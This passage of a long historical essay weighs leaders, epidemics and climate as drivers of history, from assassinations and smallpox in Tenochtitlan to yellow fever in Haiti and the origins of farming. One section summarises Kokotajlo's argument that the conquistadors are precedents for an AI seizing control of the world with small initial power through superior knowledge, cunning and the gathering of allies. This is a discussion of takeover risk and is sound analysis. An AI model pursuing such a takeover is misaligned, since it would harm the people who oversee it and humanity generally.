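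Killing an autocrat made his country 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year than if the attack had failed. The gap was 19 points after ten years, but much of it had disappeared after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect, so, as with growth, individual leaders mattered where institutions were weak.

This comparison can't show whether the deaths helped democracy or the failures hurt it, because a dictator who survives an attack may respond by crushing the opposition. Jones and Olken tried to separate the two by also comparing these countries with similar ones where nobody attacked the leader. They concluded that most of the difference came from the deaths, but this is less certain, since attackers don't choose their targets at random. Failed attempts seemed to have small effects in the opposite direction. About three quarters of attempts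 fail, so the effects roughly cancel out on average. An observer who knew only that someone was about to shoot a dictator couldn't have predicted whether the country would move toward democracy or away from it.

The results for war are more mixed. Killing a leader seemed to make small conflicts worse, and there was weak evidence that it ended large wars sooner. It made no difference to whether new wars began. Taken literally, Jones and Olken remark, this suggests that the First World War might have started even if the shots at Archduke Franz Ferdinand had missed. But an average effect is weak evidence about that one case. Franz Ferdinand isn't in their data, because he was the heir to the Austrian throne and not yet the ruler, and very few of the attacks they studied happened among great powers with armies ready to mobilise.

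### Bad weather in Munich and Kokura

Georg Elser, a German carpenter, hoped to stop the Second World War from getting worse by killing Adolf Hitler. He knew that Hitler gave a speech in the same Munich beer hall every November. On more than thirty nights in 1939, Elser hid in the hall after closing time, hollowed out the pillar behind the speaker's platform and put a time bomb inside. The bomb went off on 8 November at the time he had set and killed eight people, but Hitler had left 13 minutes earlier. Hitler normally stayed longer, but bad weather had kept him from flying back to Berlin, so he had to catch a train.

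Elser's plan was patient and ingenious, and he carried it out alone. It failed because of the weather, which he couldn't have foreseen when he set the timer days before. His failure makes it hard to dismiss the idea Tolstoy mocked in his joke about the boots, that a small accident can change history.

Nobody can say how much would have changed if Hitler had stayed for another quarter of an hour. Even with a 13-point rise in the chance of democracy, the most likely result would still have been a dictatorship. Hermann Göring, whom Hitler had named as his successor that September, had tried to avoid war with Britain during the summer. We can only guess whether he would have invaded France or the Soviet Union. But Germany's government depended unusually heavily on Hitler's decisions, and it's hard to believe that the next five years would have gone the same way without him.

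On 9 August 1945, the weather determined which city an atomic bomb destroyed. An American crew under Charles Sweeney flew the bomb to Kokura, a Japanese city with a large arsenal, with orders to drop it only if they could see the target. Cloud and smoke hid the arsenal, so after three passes the crew flew on to Nagasaki, their second choice. It was cloudy there too, but they reported a gap and dropped the bomb, which killed tens of thousands of people.

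The clouds mattered enormously to the people of both cities but probably had very little effect on the outcome of the war. The Soviet Union had just declared war on Japan, and Japan's leaders were already meeting to discuss surrender when they heard about Nagasaki. News of an atomic bomb on Kokura would presumably have affected them in much the same way. Accidents to individuals or cities don't always change the fate of a nation, and the Munich fog probably mattered more because so much depended on the man it saved.

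### Is it the leader's intelligence that matters?

Jones and Olken's figure of 1.5 percentage points reflects every difference between leaders, including beliefs, temperament, health and choice of friends. Machel, for example, nationalised land because he was a Marxist, a belief many intelligent people shared. To isolate the effect of intelligence, researchers need a way to measure it in leaders, most of whom are dead and never took a test.

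Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, estimated the IQs of 42 American presidents, from George Washington to George W. Bush. Only eight of them had direct IQ estimates, which the psychologist Catherine Cox had made in 1926 by searching biographies for signs of early achievement. A child who did at eight what most children do at twelve would get an IQ of 100 × 12/8, or 150. For the other 34 presidents, Simonton used a statistical method that fills in missing values from related measures, in this case "openness to experience" and "intellectual brilliance". Openness is a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination, and was rated mostly by experts on each president. The scores for intellectual brilliance came from judges who read anonymous character sketches and rated the presidents on adjectives such as "curious", "wise" and "insightful".

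Simonton then compared these scores with historians' ratings of the presidents. Estimated IQ had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.35 with the ratings, depending on which of Cox's four versions he used, so it explained about a tenth of the variation in ratings. Intellectual brilliance had a correlation of 0.56 and explained about 31 percent of the variation. It was also the only one of his measures that still clearly predicted the ratings after he allowed for factors such as years in office, wars and scandals.

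These IQ estimates are very rough. Simonton derived four estimates for Bush from a single openness score, and they range from 111 to 139, or from fairly bright to exceptional. Cox's method may also have given higher estimates to children whose parents could pay for tutors and keep records of their achievements.

The figure for brilliance has a different problem. Removing names from the character sketches stopped the judges from recognising the presidents, but the original biographers knew how each presidency had turned out. They would be more likely to call a president wise if his gambles had succeeded. The ratings of greatness are also opinions. Historians tend to think more highly of presidents who served in wartime or were assassinated, and they may favour presidents who read books.

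Even if we accept the scores, they don't closely match success. John Quincy Adams had the highest estimated IQ, at 165 to 175, and lost his bid for re-election. Ulysses S. Grant, whom the Wilson Quarterly's *Smart and Smarter* calls the dullest of the presidents on these estimates, had won the Civil War. Simonton himself says in the subtitle of *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (2018) that pure intelligence "doesn't suffice".

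In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) measured leaders' effects by economic growth, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the leader. They extended Jones and Olken's method back to 1875 and tested whether growth changed more when the leader who died was highly educated. According to figures quoted from the paper, annual growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after the loss of a leader with a postgraduate qualification, such as a doctorate or a law degree, but by only 0.05 points after the loss of a leader without one.

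Education is a poor stand-in for intelligence, though, since Strenze found that parents' status predicts education almost as well as intelligence does. A leader with a doctorate may also have better advisers, more foreign contacts or a richer family. Illness makes the timing of a leader's departure close to random, but not the leader's education. The countries and decades that put lawyers and professors in charge may differ in other ways from those that put generals in charge.

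Both studies suggest that ability helps somewhat. As a rough calculation, suppose a leader's ability correlates with their overall effect on growth at 0.34, about as strongly as presidents' estimated IQs correlate with their ratings. A leader one standard deviation abler than average would then add about 0.34 × 1.5, or 0.5 percentage points of growth a year. That is a worthwhile gain, but about nine tenths of the variation in leaders' effects would be unrelated to ability. Who holds an office can matter enormously even if their intelligence matters much less, because the office amplifies the effects of whatever they believe or want.

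### Clever kings and incapable ones

The best evidence that a ruler's ability can matter in its own right comes from Europe's royal families, which chose rulers by birth. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 reigns in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. They started from the 1913 work of the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods, who graded each ruler's mental ability and each state's fortunes as good, bad or in between. The two grades were correlated, but Woods had assigned both, so he may have assumed that successful rulers were clever.

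So Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding, which affected rulers' ability without anyone intending it to. Royal cousins had married each other for generations without knowing that this could harm their children's minds, and the family trees were so tangled that even a couple who looked distantly related might share many ancestors. Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the differences in ability that went with inbreeding, so they could largely rule out that a state's success had made its ruler look clever. They also replaced Woods's grades for the states with records of territory and city populations. An increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability expanded the state's territory by 16 percent and its urban population by 14 percent over a reign. Ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other bodies seriously limited the monarch's power.

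Inbreeding can affect more than a ruler's intelligence. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that about three quarters of its effect came through cognitive ability, but they call that part of their analysis exploratory. Because inbreeding does harm, their method is better at measuring what a country lost under an incapable ruler than what it would have gained from a brilliant one.

Royal succession also allowed a far wider range of ability than most modern systems do. Sweden's elected politicians, for instance, are abler than average. Carlos II of Spain, who became king at four, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. He didn't talk until he was four or walk until he was eight. No modern party would nominate him, and no general would follow him into a coup. When a system lets people like Carlos rule, intelligence will explain more of the difference between good and bad reigns.

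Carlos also mattered in a way that had nothing to do with his intelligence. He died in 1700 without an heir, and the powers of Europe fought for more than a decade over who should succeed him, as they could have done if he had been brilliant but childless.

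## How often did disease decide who won?

Until the twentieth century, disease usually killed more soldiers than fighting did. But it didn't usually decide who won, because both armies tended to fall ill. To change the result, an epidemic has to hit one side harder or kill somebody that side can't replace. We can't estimate how often this happened, because nobody has a complete list of wars and epidemics, and the famous cases are well known because disease seemed to matter in them. But those cases do show how an epidemic can help one side, and whether the losers could have done anything about it.

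### Smallpox in Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He soon took the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, hostage in his capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. On 30 June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and nearly destroyed them. Smallpox then reached Tenochtitlan for the first time, and the city fell to Cortés in August 1521.

McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, reconstructs the epidemic from Spanish records and from texts in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. The disease arrived near Veracruz in April 1520 with a fleet that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés. It reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in September or October and lasted about sixty days. It killed Cuitlahuac, the emperor who had driven out the Spaniards, after a reign of eighty days. New Aztec rulers usually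 secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them, but Cuitlahuac's young successor had no time for that, and Cortés won the towns over one by one. Nobody resisted when he entered Texcoco, near the capital. One of his soldiers, Bernal Díaz, explained that many warriors there were still too weak from smallpox to fight.

Nobody knows how many people died. PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs* puts the capital's losses at 40 percent in a year. EBSCO's *Aztec Empire smallpox epidemic* gives 2 to 5 million dead, which is hard to interpret because estimates of Mexico's population before the conquest run from 4.5 million to 30 million. The historian Francis Brooks argued that the outbreak was mild, and that later writers got the idea of a catastrophe from a friar who wanted a parallel with the plagues of Egypt. McCaa rejected this argument because too many independent reports contradict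 it, including a Spanish judge's letter from August 1520 and local annals that record smallpox as the event of the year. He thinks between a tenth and half of the population died, perhaps near the middle of that range.

Even a death rate of 30 percent doesn't explain the result by itself, because smallpox killed Cortés's allies too. In the final siege he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so roughly 99 percent of his soldiers were as vulnerable as the Aztecs. An epidemic that kills 30 percent of both sides leaves the odds much as they were. Smallpox probably helped Cortés more by killing Cuitlahuac and unsettling Aztec alliances. Cortés was also lucky that Maxixcatzin, a ruler of the city-state of Tlaxcala, didn't die of smallpox until he had persuaded his people to stand by the Spaniards after their defeat in June 1520.

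Neither the Aztecs nor the Spaniards could cure smallpox, but the Spaniards knew that nursing helped. A Spanish medical manual from before 1431 recommended barley water, chicken broth and fruit, and told healthy people to keep away from the sick. In Mexico almost everybody fell ill at once, so nobody could fetch water or make bread, and many of the sick starved.

To show how much nursing can matter, McCaa cites an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898 and 1899. Of 421 infected people who accepted care, 24 died, or 6 percent. In a settlement about half that size that declined care, 163 people died, or 74 percent. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. In Mexico, a chronicler from Texcoco wrote in the 1580s that people survived later outbreaks better because experience had taught them to wrap up warmly and use other remedies.

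### The war before Pizarro

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa in Peru in November 1532. Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huascar in a war over the throne. That war followed the death of their father, Huayna Capac, in about 1527. Many histories say he died of smallpox that had spread overland from Spanish settlements further north. If so, disease had helped cause a war that badly weakened the empire before Pizarro arrived.

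The smallpox diagnosis is doubtful, however. McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, call the written evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "thin and contradictory". Few chronicles clearly state that Huayna Capac died of smallpox. Some doctors have suggested bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes.

In 2026, geneticists reported smallpox DNA in the remains of two people from an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* describes this as the first direct molecular evidence of the virus there in the early colonial era. According to Scientific American's *Chilean mummies reveal a lost lineage of smallpox*, the two people lived between 1492 and 1631, so the find can't show whether smallpox reached the region before Pizarro.

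Even if an epidemic did kill Huayna Capac, a fatal accident might have started the same war and given Pizarro the disputed succession he needed. Osprey Publishing's *The Inca Civil War* explains that the emperor's sons Huascar and Atahualpa came from royal bloodlines that had competed for generations. Huascar had the title and the capital, while the best troops and generals were loyal to Atahualpa.

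The Incas could hardly have prepared for an unknown disease, but better information might have saved them from the ambush. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, read a nineteenth-century history of the conquests and posted his conclusions in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. Pizarro had talked to Cortés before setting out. The Incas had heard nothing about the fall of Mexico, so Atahualpa let the Spaniards past his forts and went to meet them with unarmed followers. His people kept obeying his orders after the Spaniards seized him.

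### Could the conquistadors have won without disease?

Kokotajlo argues that they could in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a reply to people, including Grace, who doubted that an AI could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. Afonso de Albuquerque, the third conqueror he discusses, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s, usually with about a thousand soldiers. No epidemic helped Afonso, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

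Kokotajlo thinks that three such conquests, by men from one corner of Europe in one generation, are too many to explain by luck or genius. He credits somewhat better technology and "strategic and diplomatic cunning", but traces the cunning to experience. The Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts around Africa for decades, and the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, whereas the people they attacked had never dealt with such invaders. The cunning was therefore an advantage in accumulated knowledge, and isn't evidence that Cortés was cleverer than Cuitlahuac.

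In a reply to the essay, Matthew Barnett attributed the Spanish victory mainly to disease. He cited estimates that it killed 90 percent or more of the native population, and argued that a country with such losses has no chain of command left. Kokotajlo answered that the Spaniards were so outnumbered that their victory would have been surprising even against a tenth as many people. But the 90 percent figure covers several generations of epidemics, and the toll in 1520 was probably nearer 30 percent. This undercuts Barnett's figure more than his point about command, since a state can lose its commanders without losing nine tenths of its people.

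Barnett and Kokotajlo also each proposed a comparison. Barnett pointed to Africa, where Europeans conquered little before the late nineteenth century, by which time they had quinine to protect them from malaria. Kokotajlo pointed to the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of all Europeans around 1350, yet no small band of foreign adventurers took over a kingdom. Neither comparison is very close, because in Africa the Europeans were the ones who lacked immunity, and in 1350 there was no immune army ready to invade Europe.

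After his reading, Kokotajlo estimated that Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 percent. He noted that Cortés had ruled through Moctezuma for months before the disease arrived, and that the Aztecs rose against him after his men massacred nobles at a festival. This interpretation is reasonable, but the range is so wide that Barnett could still be mostly right about Mexico.

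Afonso's career shows that a small force could do a great deal without help from disease, but not that it could conquer a country of several million people. He took ports and left the inland empires alone, and he owed a lot to Portuguese warships, which nothing else in the region could match. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, so he never completely closed the old trade route through the Red Sea.

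The historian Matthew Restall objects to the picture of a few Spaniards defeating an empire. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he stresses that the Tlaxcalans and other peoples fought for their own reasons against an old enemy. He gives disease an important part in the conquest, alongside native disunity and steel weapons. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo comes close to Restall's view when he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies. A huge native coalition captured Tenochtitlan, but it is harder to explain why the Spaniards ended up in charge.

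The Aztecs might also have lost even if the Spaniards had lacked any one of these advantages. One reader quoted the military historian Bret Devereaux, who thinks that disease, steel, horses or disciplined infantry would each probably have been enough for an Old World army to win. If he is right, smallpox helped to defeat the Aztecs in 1521, but they would have lost without it, perhaps a few years later. Disease would then not count as a main driver under the test that asks whether changing a factor changes the outcome.

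### Epidemics under colonial rule

Disease may have helped the Spaniards more in keeping Mexico than in conquering it. By most estimates, the native population fell by more than half during the sixteenth century, and by over 90 percent in some tropical lowlands, which left far fewer people to drive the Spaniards out.

Many historians doubt that germs alone did this. *Beyond Germs* (Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund, 2015), which is mostly about North America, argues that war, slavery, hunger and displacement exposed people to infection and made them more likely to die of it. David Jones's *Virgin Soils Revisited* also criticises the idea that Native Americans died mainly because their bodies were defenceless. McCaa also finds no proof of a genetic weakness, although the population's lack of genetic variety may have made the virus deadlier as it passed between relatives. He quotes a Spanish judge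 who wrote in 1565 that excessive taxes and mistreatment had reduced the population as much as illness had.

This explains the long decline better than it explains the epidemic of 1520. The Aztecs had already expelled the Spaniards when smallpox struck Tenochtitlan, so forced labour under Spanish rule can't have weakened the people there, though fighting may have. The first outbreak was unusual in how much damage it did before colonial rule began.

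### Yellow fever in Saint-Domingue

In the Caribbean, disease often worked against European invaders. Mosquitoes spread yellow fever, which tends to be mild in children and leaves survivors immune for life, so people who grew up with it had a great advantage over soldiers newly arrived from Europe. In *Mosquito Empires* (2010), J. R. McNeill describes how the British admiral Francis Hosier lost almost his entire crew to the fever while trying to blockade a Spanish treasure fleet in 1727. According to Katherine Arner's review of the book, McNeill considers yellow fever one of Spain's most effective weapons for defending its colonies.

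The most famous victims were the soldiers whom Napoleon Bonaparte sent to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Enslaved people there had rebelled in 1791 and won their freedom, and one of their leaders, Toussaint Louverture, had made himself governor for life. The expedition arrived in February 1802 under Charles Leclerc, Bonaparte's brother-in-law, with an initial force of about 20,000 men. Philippe Girard counts 32 ships of the line and 22 frigates, two thirds of the French navy. Louverture had surrendered by May, and in June the French shipped him to France as a prisoner.

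By then the fever had begun. Montana State University reports that Leclerc had lost a third of his force by the end of April, though that figure presumably includes losses in battle. He died of yellow fever in November. France kept sending reinforcements, and estimates of the total number of soldiers sent range from about 35,000 to more than 60,000. Most of them died, the majority from disease. The survivors surrendered in November 1803, and Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804. Bonaparte had meanwhile sold Louisiana to the United States, a decision that *The 1802 Saint-Domingue Yellow Fever Epidemic and the Louisiana Purchase* (2013) connects with the epidemic.

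The French had plenty of warning. Britain had tried to take the same colony between 1793 and 1798, when up to 70 percent of the British soldiers who caught yellow fever in the West Indies died. French officers knew that newcomers died in the hot, wet months, but not that mosquitoes spread the disease. Many doctors blamed bad air from swamps, which led to the sensible advice to move troops into the hills, where there were fewer mosquitoes. Leclerc could follow this advice only in part, because he needed the ports.

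In February 1802 Louverture wrote to his general Jean-Jacques Dessalines that the rainy season would rid them of their enemies, and that until then they should burn and destroy. He knew no more than Leclerc did about what caused the fever, but he had seen what it did to the British. Because he planned his war around it, the epidemic wasn't simply good luck for the rebels.

Disease was also only one of the reasons France lost the war. In the summer of 1802, when Leclerc's army was already dying, news arrived that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. Dessalines and other black officers, who had been serving with the French since the spring, rejoined the rebellion that October. In May 1803 Britain and France returned to war, and the British navy cut the colony off. With a healthy army, Leclerc might well have held the towns, but he would still have faced hundreds of thousands of people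 who had been free for nearly a decade and had good reason to fight.

### How deadly was the plague of Justinian?

Historians can disagree about whether an epidemic mattered at all. In 541 bubonic plague reached the eastern Roman Empire while the emperor Justinian was trying to reconquer the lost western provinces. The historian Procopius, who was in Constantinople, wrote that more than 10,000 people a day died there at the peak. Kyle Harper argues in *The Fate of Rome* (2017) that the plague may have killed about half the empire's people, and that the plague and a colder climate ruined Justinian's hopes of restoring the old empire.

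If the Justinianic Plague killed half the taxpayers and farmers, dated documents and inscriptions should have become rarer, governments should have changed their coinage and laws, and pollen in lake mud should show wild plants replacing crops. Lee Mordechai and colleagues (2019) looked for these signs in *The Justinianic Plague: An inconsequential pandemic?* and found mostly continuity. They also found few mass graves that clearly belonged to the plague. They don't deny that many people died in Constantinople, but they don't think what happened there represents the whole Mediterranean.

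Peter Sarris, a historian at Cambridge, replied that several of these measures are too crude to detect a sudden loss. Researchers often can't date a layer of pollen to within several decades, and papyri survive by chance from a few places in Egypt. He also takes the laws more seriously. In 544 Justinian complained that workers were demanding two or three times their usual wages, as they might if many of their competitors had died. Geneticists have found the plague bacterium in sixth-century graves as far away as eastern England, where no written source from the time mentions it. The plague therefore spread widely, but we can't work out from a few infected skeletons what share of the population died.

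Harper's figure of one half looks too high for the empire as a whole, and calling the plague "inconsequential" looks too strong. The uncertainty about the death toll matters for any claim about what drives history, because a plague could explain almost any later defeat if it killed half the population, but very few if it killed a twentieth.

### Inoculation and vaccination

Clever people in 1520 could do little about smallpox. An Aztec genius might have worked out the value of nursing and isolation, but would have had about sixty days to do so and convince others in a city where nearly everyone was ill. By the eighteenth century, armies had a defence against the disease.

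The defence against smallpox was inoculation, putting matter from a smallpox sore into a cut in a healthy person's skin. This usually caused a mild case and then lifelong immunity. People in parts of Africa and Asia had done it for generations without knowing why it worked. In Boston an enslaved African called Onesimus described it to the minister Cotton Mather, and during an epidemic in 1721 the doctor Zabdiel Boylston tried it on about 240 people. Six of them (2.5 percent) died, compared with more than 800 (about 14 percent) of the nearly 6,000 Bostonians who caught smallpox naturally. The volunteers may have been healthier to start with, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

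In the winter of 1775–76, smallpox crippled an American army outside Quebec and helped to end its invasion of Canada. British soldiers suffered less because more of them had already had the disease or been inoculated. George Washington hesitated to inoculate his own troops, since they would be in bed for weeks and could infect others. In February 1777 he ordered it anyway, and tried to keep it secret so that the British wouldn't attack while his men were ill. Smallpox never again crippled his army as it had at Quebec, though nobody can show that the order won the war.

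In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner tested a safer method. Country people said that milkmaids who caught cowpox, a mild disease, never got smallpox. Jenner infected a boy with cowpox and later exposed him to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. In 1803 Spain sent the vaccine to its colonies by passing cowpox from arm to arm among 22 orphan boys during the voyage. The vaccine reached Mexico in 1804, nearly three centuries after Cortés and more than half a century before most doctors accepted that germs cause disease.

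So the effects of disease always depended partly on what people knew, but for most of history the useful knowledge was practical and grew slowly. Useful knowledge about yellow fever took even longer to arrive. The Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay proposed in 1881 that mosquitoes carried the disease, and American army doctors confirmed this in 1900, a century too late to help Leclerc. A campaign against mosquitoes then almost eliminated yellow fever from Havana within about a year.

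Knowing how to prevent a disease wasn't enough to get rid of it, either. Smallpox killed something like 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than a hundred years after Jenner introduced vaccination. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign, more than 10 million people a year were still catching it. Vaccinating everybody had proved too difficult in many poor countries, so teams began to search for cases and vaccinate the people around each one. This worked partly because smallpox causes an obvious rash, which made cases easy to spot, and doesn't infect animals, which could otherwise have passed it back to people. The campaign also needed freeze-dried vaccine that could survive the heat, and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, in October 1977, was Ali Maow Maalin,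 a hospital cook in Somalia who had avoided vaccination because he thought the injection would hurt.

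## Did climate and geography set the timetable of civilisation?

The Aztecs lived on maize and the Spaniards on wheat, and neither could have fed a city or an army without farms. The first known farmers lived in the Near East soon after the last glacial period ended, about 11,600 years ago. People with brains as big as modern ones had already lived through an earlier warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago and lasted roughly 20,000 years, but archaeologists have found no sign that they farmed. Either those people lacked some mental ability that later people had, or something external held them back.

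### The minimum-intelligence argument

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen has suggested that humans have roughly the least intelligence that civilisation requires. If less intelligent ancestors could have built a civilisation, they would have done so, and their descendants would now face the same problems with less intelligence to solve them.

Technically Exists' blog post *How intelligent are we?* gives a clear version of the argument with dates. Evolution took about 50 million years to turn the brain of a rat-like animal into an ape's, and about 5 million more to turn that into a human's. Civilisation has existed for only about 12,000 years, too short a time for brains to change much. So a species that becomes just clever enough to build cities will build them before it can become much cleverer.

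Bostrom wrote in 2009 that human brain power was arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation developed. If he and Gwern are right, farming began when it did because people had become clever enough.

Douglas Reay (2012), in *How minimal is our intelligence?*, replied that climate and food explain the timing better. A city needs a food supply that survives bad years, so its farmers need crops that store well, and several kinds in case a pest destroys one. The Fertile Crescent, an arc of land from the Persian Gulf to the eastern Mediterranean, had an unusually wide choice of suitable wild grains, and its long dry season favoured plants with big, storable seeds. On Reay's account, civilisation began there once the climate had stabilised.

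That doesn't explain why civilisation didn't begin 130,000 years ago, when the climate was also warm. Reay's explanation involved DHA, a fatty acid that human brains need to develop. He wrote that early humans got it from fish in African lakes and rivers, and couldn't move far from the water until about 80,000 years ago, when a new gene let them make it from other foods. In his account, they couldn't reach the Fertile Crescent before then.

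### Checking Reay's facts

The gene can't explain the timing. Reay's source was probably *Adaptive Evolution of the FADS Gene Cluster within Africa* (Mathias, Fu and colleagues, 2012), which studied genes that affect how efficiently the body makes DHA from plant foods. It found that efficient versions had become nearly universal in Africa, and dated their spread to 85,000 years ago, give or take 84,000. *Evolution of Hominin Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Metabolism* (Harris, Ruczinski and colleagues, 2019) traced the efficient versions to a common ancestor about 688,000 years ago, long before the earlier warm period.

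Nearly all Native American ancestry carries the less efficient version of the FADS genes. *Diet-Gene Interactions and PUFA Metabolism* puts the efficient version's share in native American populations below 5 percent, so the people who domesticated maize and built Tenochtitlan evidently did so without it. In Europe, according to *The role of Beringia in human adaptation to Arctic conditions*, its share was under 10 percent 10,000 years ago and is 60 to 75 percent today, so most of the rise there happened after farming had begun elsewhere. Mathieson (2020), in *Limited Evidence for Selection at the FADS Locus in Native American Populations*, thinks natural selection acted on these genes repeatedly because diets kept changing. Changes in diet seem to have driven changes in the genes more than the reverse.

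Reay also says that hunter-gatherers such as the San of southern Africa averaged one person per acre, which is about 247 people per square kilometre, slightly more than in Germany today. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) uses one person per square kilometre as a "very optimistic" figure for hunter-gatherers, and San groups in the Kalahari lived at closer to a tenth of that density. The mistake doesn't hurt Reay's argument, because a city without farms is even less likely if wild food supports fewer people than he thought.

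Reay's account of the first city has problems too. He chose Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, and wrote that it eventually had 65,000 people on 54 acres, which would make it about ten times as crowded as Manhattan. A reader objected that he had partly confused Ur with Uruk, another Sumerian city, which most archaeologists consider older and where writing probably began, a little before 3000 BC. Reay answered that the cities of Sumer were close together and exchanged ideas, and that his points about calories and grain apply to all of them.

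That's fair about the timing, but Reay also treated Ur as the place where civilisation finally took hold after several failed starts. Another reader thought this was the winners' version of history, since conquerors destroy their rivals' records. Around 4000 BC, roughly as early as Uruk was growing, people in what is now Ukraine lived in settlements of several hundred hectares, which they abandoned within a few centuries. Nobody knows exactly why Uruk outlasted them.

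### Genes, nutrition and the long wait for cities

Reay concluded that people 100,000 years ago wouldn't have built a civilisation much sooner even with all of today's genes for intelligence. One commenter pointed out that Gwern's claim was about people's actual intelligence, which also depends on food and health. Another reader estimated that a lack of iodine and iron alone can lower IQ by 15 points. Reay suggested that populations with more calories can support brains that use more energy. If better food had raised intelligence after the ice age, and that had set off civilisation, Gwern would still be right.

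Better nutrition could explain why modern people score higher on intelligence tests than their great-grandparents, but it is a weak, though possible, explanation for the start of farming. There is little sign that diets improved before farming began, and Reay himself notes that hunter-gatherers seem to have been better fed than the early farmers who replaced them.

Another commenter argued that if humans had been more than clever enough and had needed only a good climate, cities should have followed within a century or so. Instead they took about 6,000 years.

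The delay does not count against Reay, because even a very clever person could not have invented a city. Cities depended on a great deal of accumulated knowledge, including bred crops, tame animals, storage, irrigation, record-keeping and some way of getting thousands of strangers to obey the same rules. Richerson and Boyd argue in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* that humans evolved the capacity to build up culture over several hundred thousand years, and developed the institutions that hold large societies together only much later. More intelligent people might have developed those institutions faster, so the delay is also compatible with Bostrom's claim that brain power limited the pace.

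### Why farming may have been impossible in the ice age

Richerson and his colleagues make a more careful case for climate than Reay did. They argue that farming was impossible during the last glacial period of the Pleistocene and, in the long run, unavoidable in the Holocene, the warm period since.

The glacial climate probably had worse problems than cold. Ice cores from Greenland show that it shifted abruptly between warmer and colder states, sometimes within a decade or two. Sediments off California also record swings in water temperature of about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Large areas were very dry. Carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow, made up about 190 parts per million of the air, rising to about 250 by the start of the Holocene.

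Richerson and colleagues note that even in today's mild conditions, bad weather destroys perhaps a tenth of a country's crops. They suggest that disasters which now come every century might once have come every decade. Hunter-gatherers could cope by switching to whichever plants were doing well that year, but farmers have to commit to a few species. Reay thought storing food could solve this, but Richerson and colleagues think storage works well between seasons and poorly over several bad years.

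The Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean provide a rough test of whether climate determined when farming began. During a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, they settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. Then the cold came back for over a thousand years, and they returned to a wandering life. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout this cold spell, which suggests that unstable weather mattered separately from carbon dioxide levels. Farming began in the same region after the climate warmed again. At Ohalo II, a much older camp by the Sea of Galilee, Ainit Snir and colleagues (2015) found weeds of the kind that grow in tilled soil, and proposed that people had tried small-scale cultivation there 23,000 years ago. If so, people had the idea of planting seeds long before farming became established, and something else delayed it.

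Some archaeologists preferred a different explanation, that human numbers grew slowly until hunger forced people to farm. Richerson and colleagues show with a standard model of population growth that this would have happened far too early. Let r be the yearly growth rate when food is plentiful, and z the population as a share of the most that the land can feed. The time needed to get from a share z₀ to a share z is

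t = (1/r) × [ln(z/(1 − z)) − ln(z₀/(1 − z₀))].

At 1 percent growth a year, going from 1 percent full to 99 percent full takes

(4.6 + 4.6)/0.01 = 920 years.

Starting with only 10,000 people in the whole Old World adds just 500 years or so. Modern humans had lived as sophisticated hunter-gatherers for at least 30,000 years before the Holocene, so they must have run short of food many times without becoming farmers.

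On this account, farming could develop only as fast as people improved their methods. In the Near East, they took about 4,000 years to go from ordinary hunting and gathering to settled farming villages. The glacial climate never stayed stable for that long, so people who needed 4,000 years could not have developed farming during it. But a species that could have done it in 400 years might have fitted the whole process into one of the calmer spells. Climate and human ability, or at least the speed at which humans accumulated knowledge, may therefore have jointly determined when farming began.

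Climate does less to explain why nobody farmed in the earlier warm period. Carbon dioxide was plentiful then, and some records suggest about 10,000 years of stable weather, although others suggest the weather was less stable. Richerson and colleagues think that people at the time very likely lacked both the mental and the cultural capacity to develop farming. Their view supports much of Gwern's argument.

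Later evidence is mixed. Archaeologists have found shell beads at Bizmoune Cave in Morocco that are more than 140,000 years old, so some people were already making ornaments before the earlier warm period. But Simon Neubauer and colleagues (2018) measured fossil skulls and found that brains reached their modern size by about 300,000 years ago and their modern rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether the new shape improved thinking.

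### What ten inventions of farming show about chance

People invented farming about ten times. Richerson and colleagues list seven well-understood centres, including the Near East, northern China, central Mexico and the Andes, and two that were still in dispute when they wrote. The crops differed from place to place. In eastern North America, people were growing sunflowers, goosefoot and squash about 6,000 years ago, long before maize reached them from Mexico.

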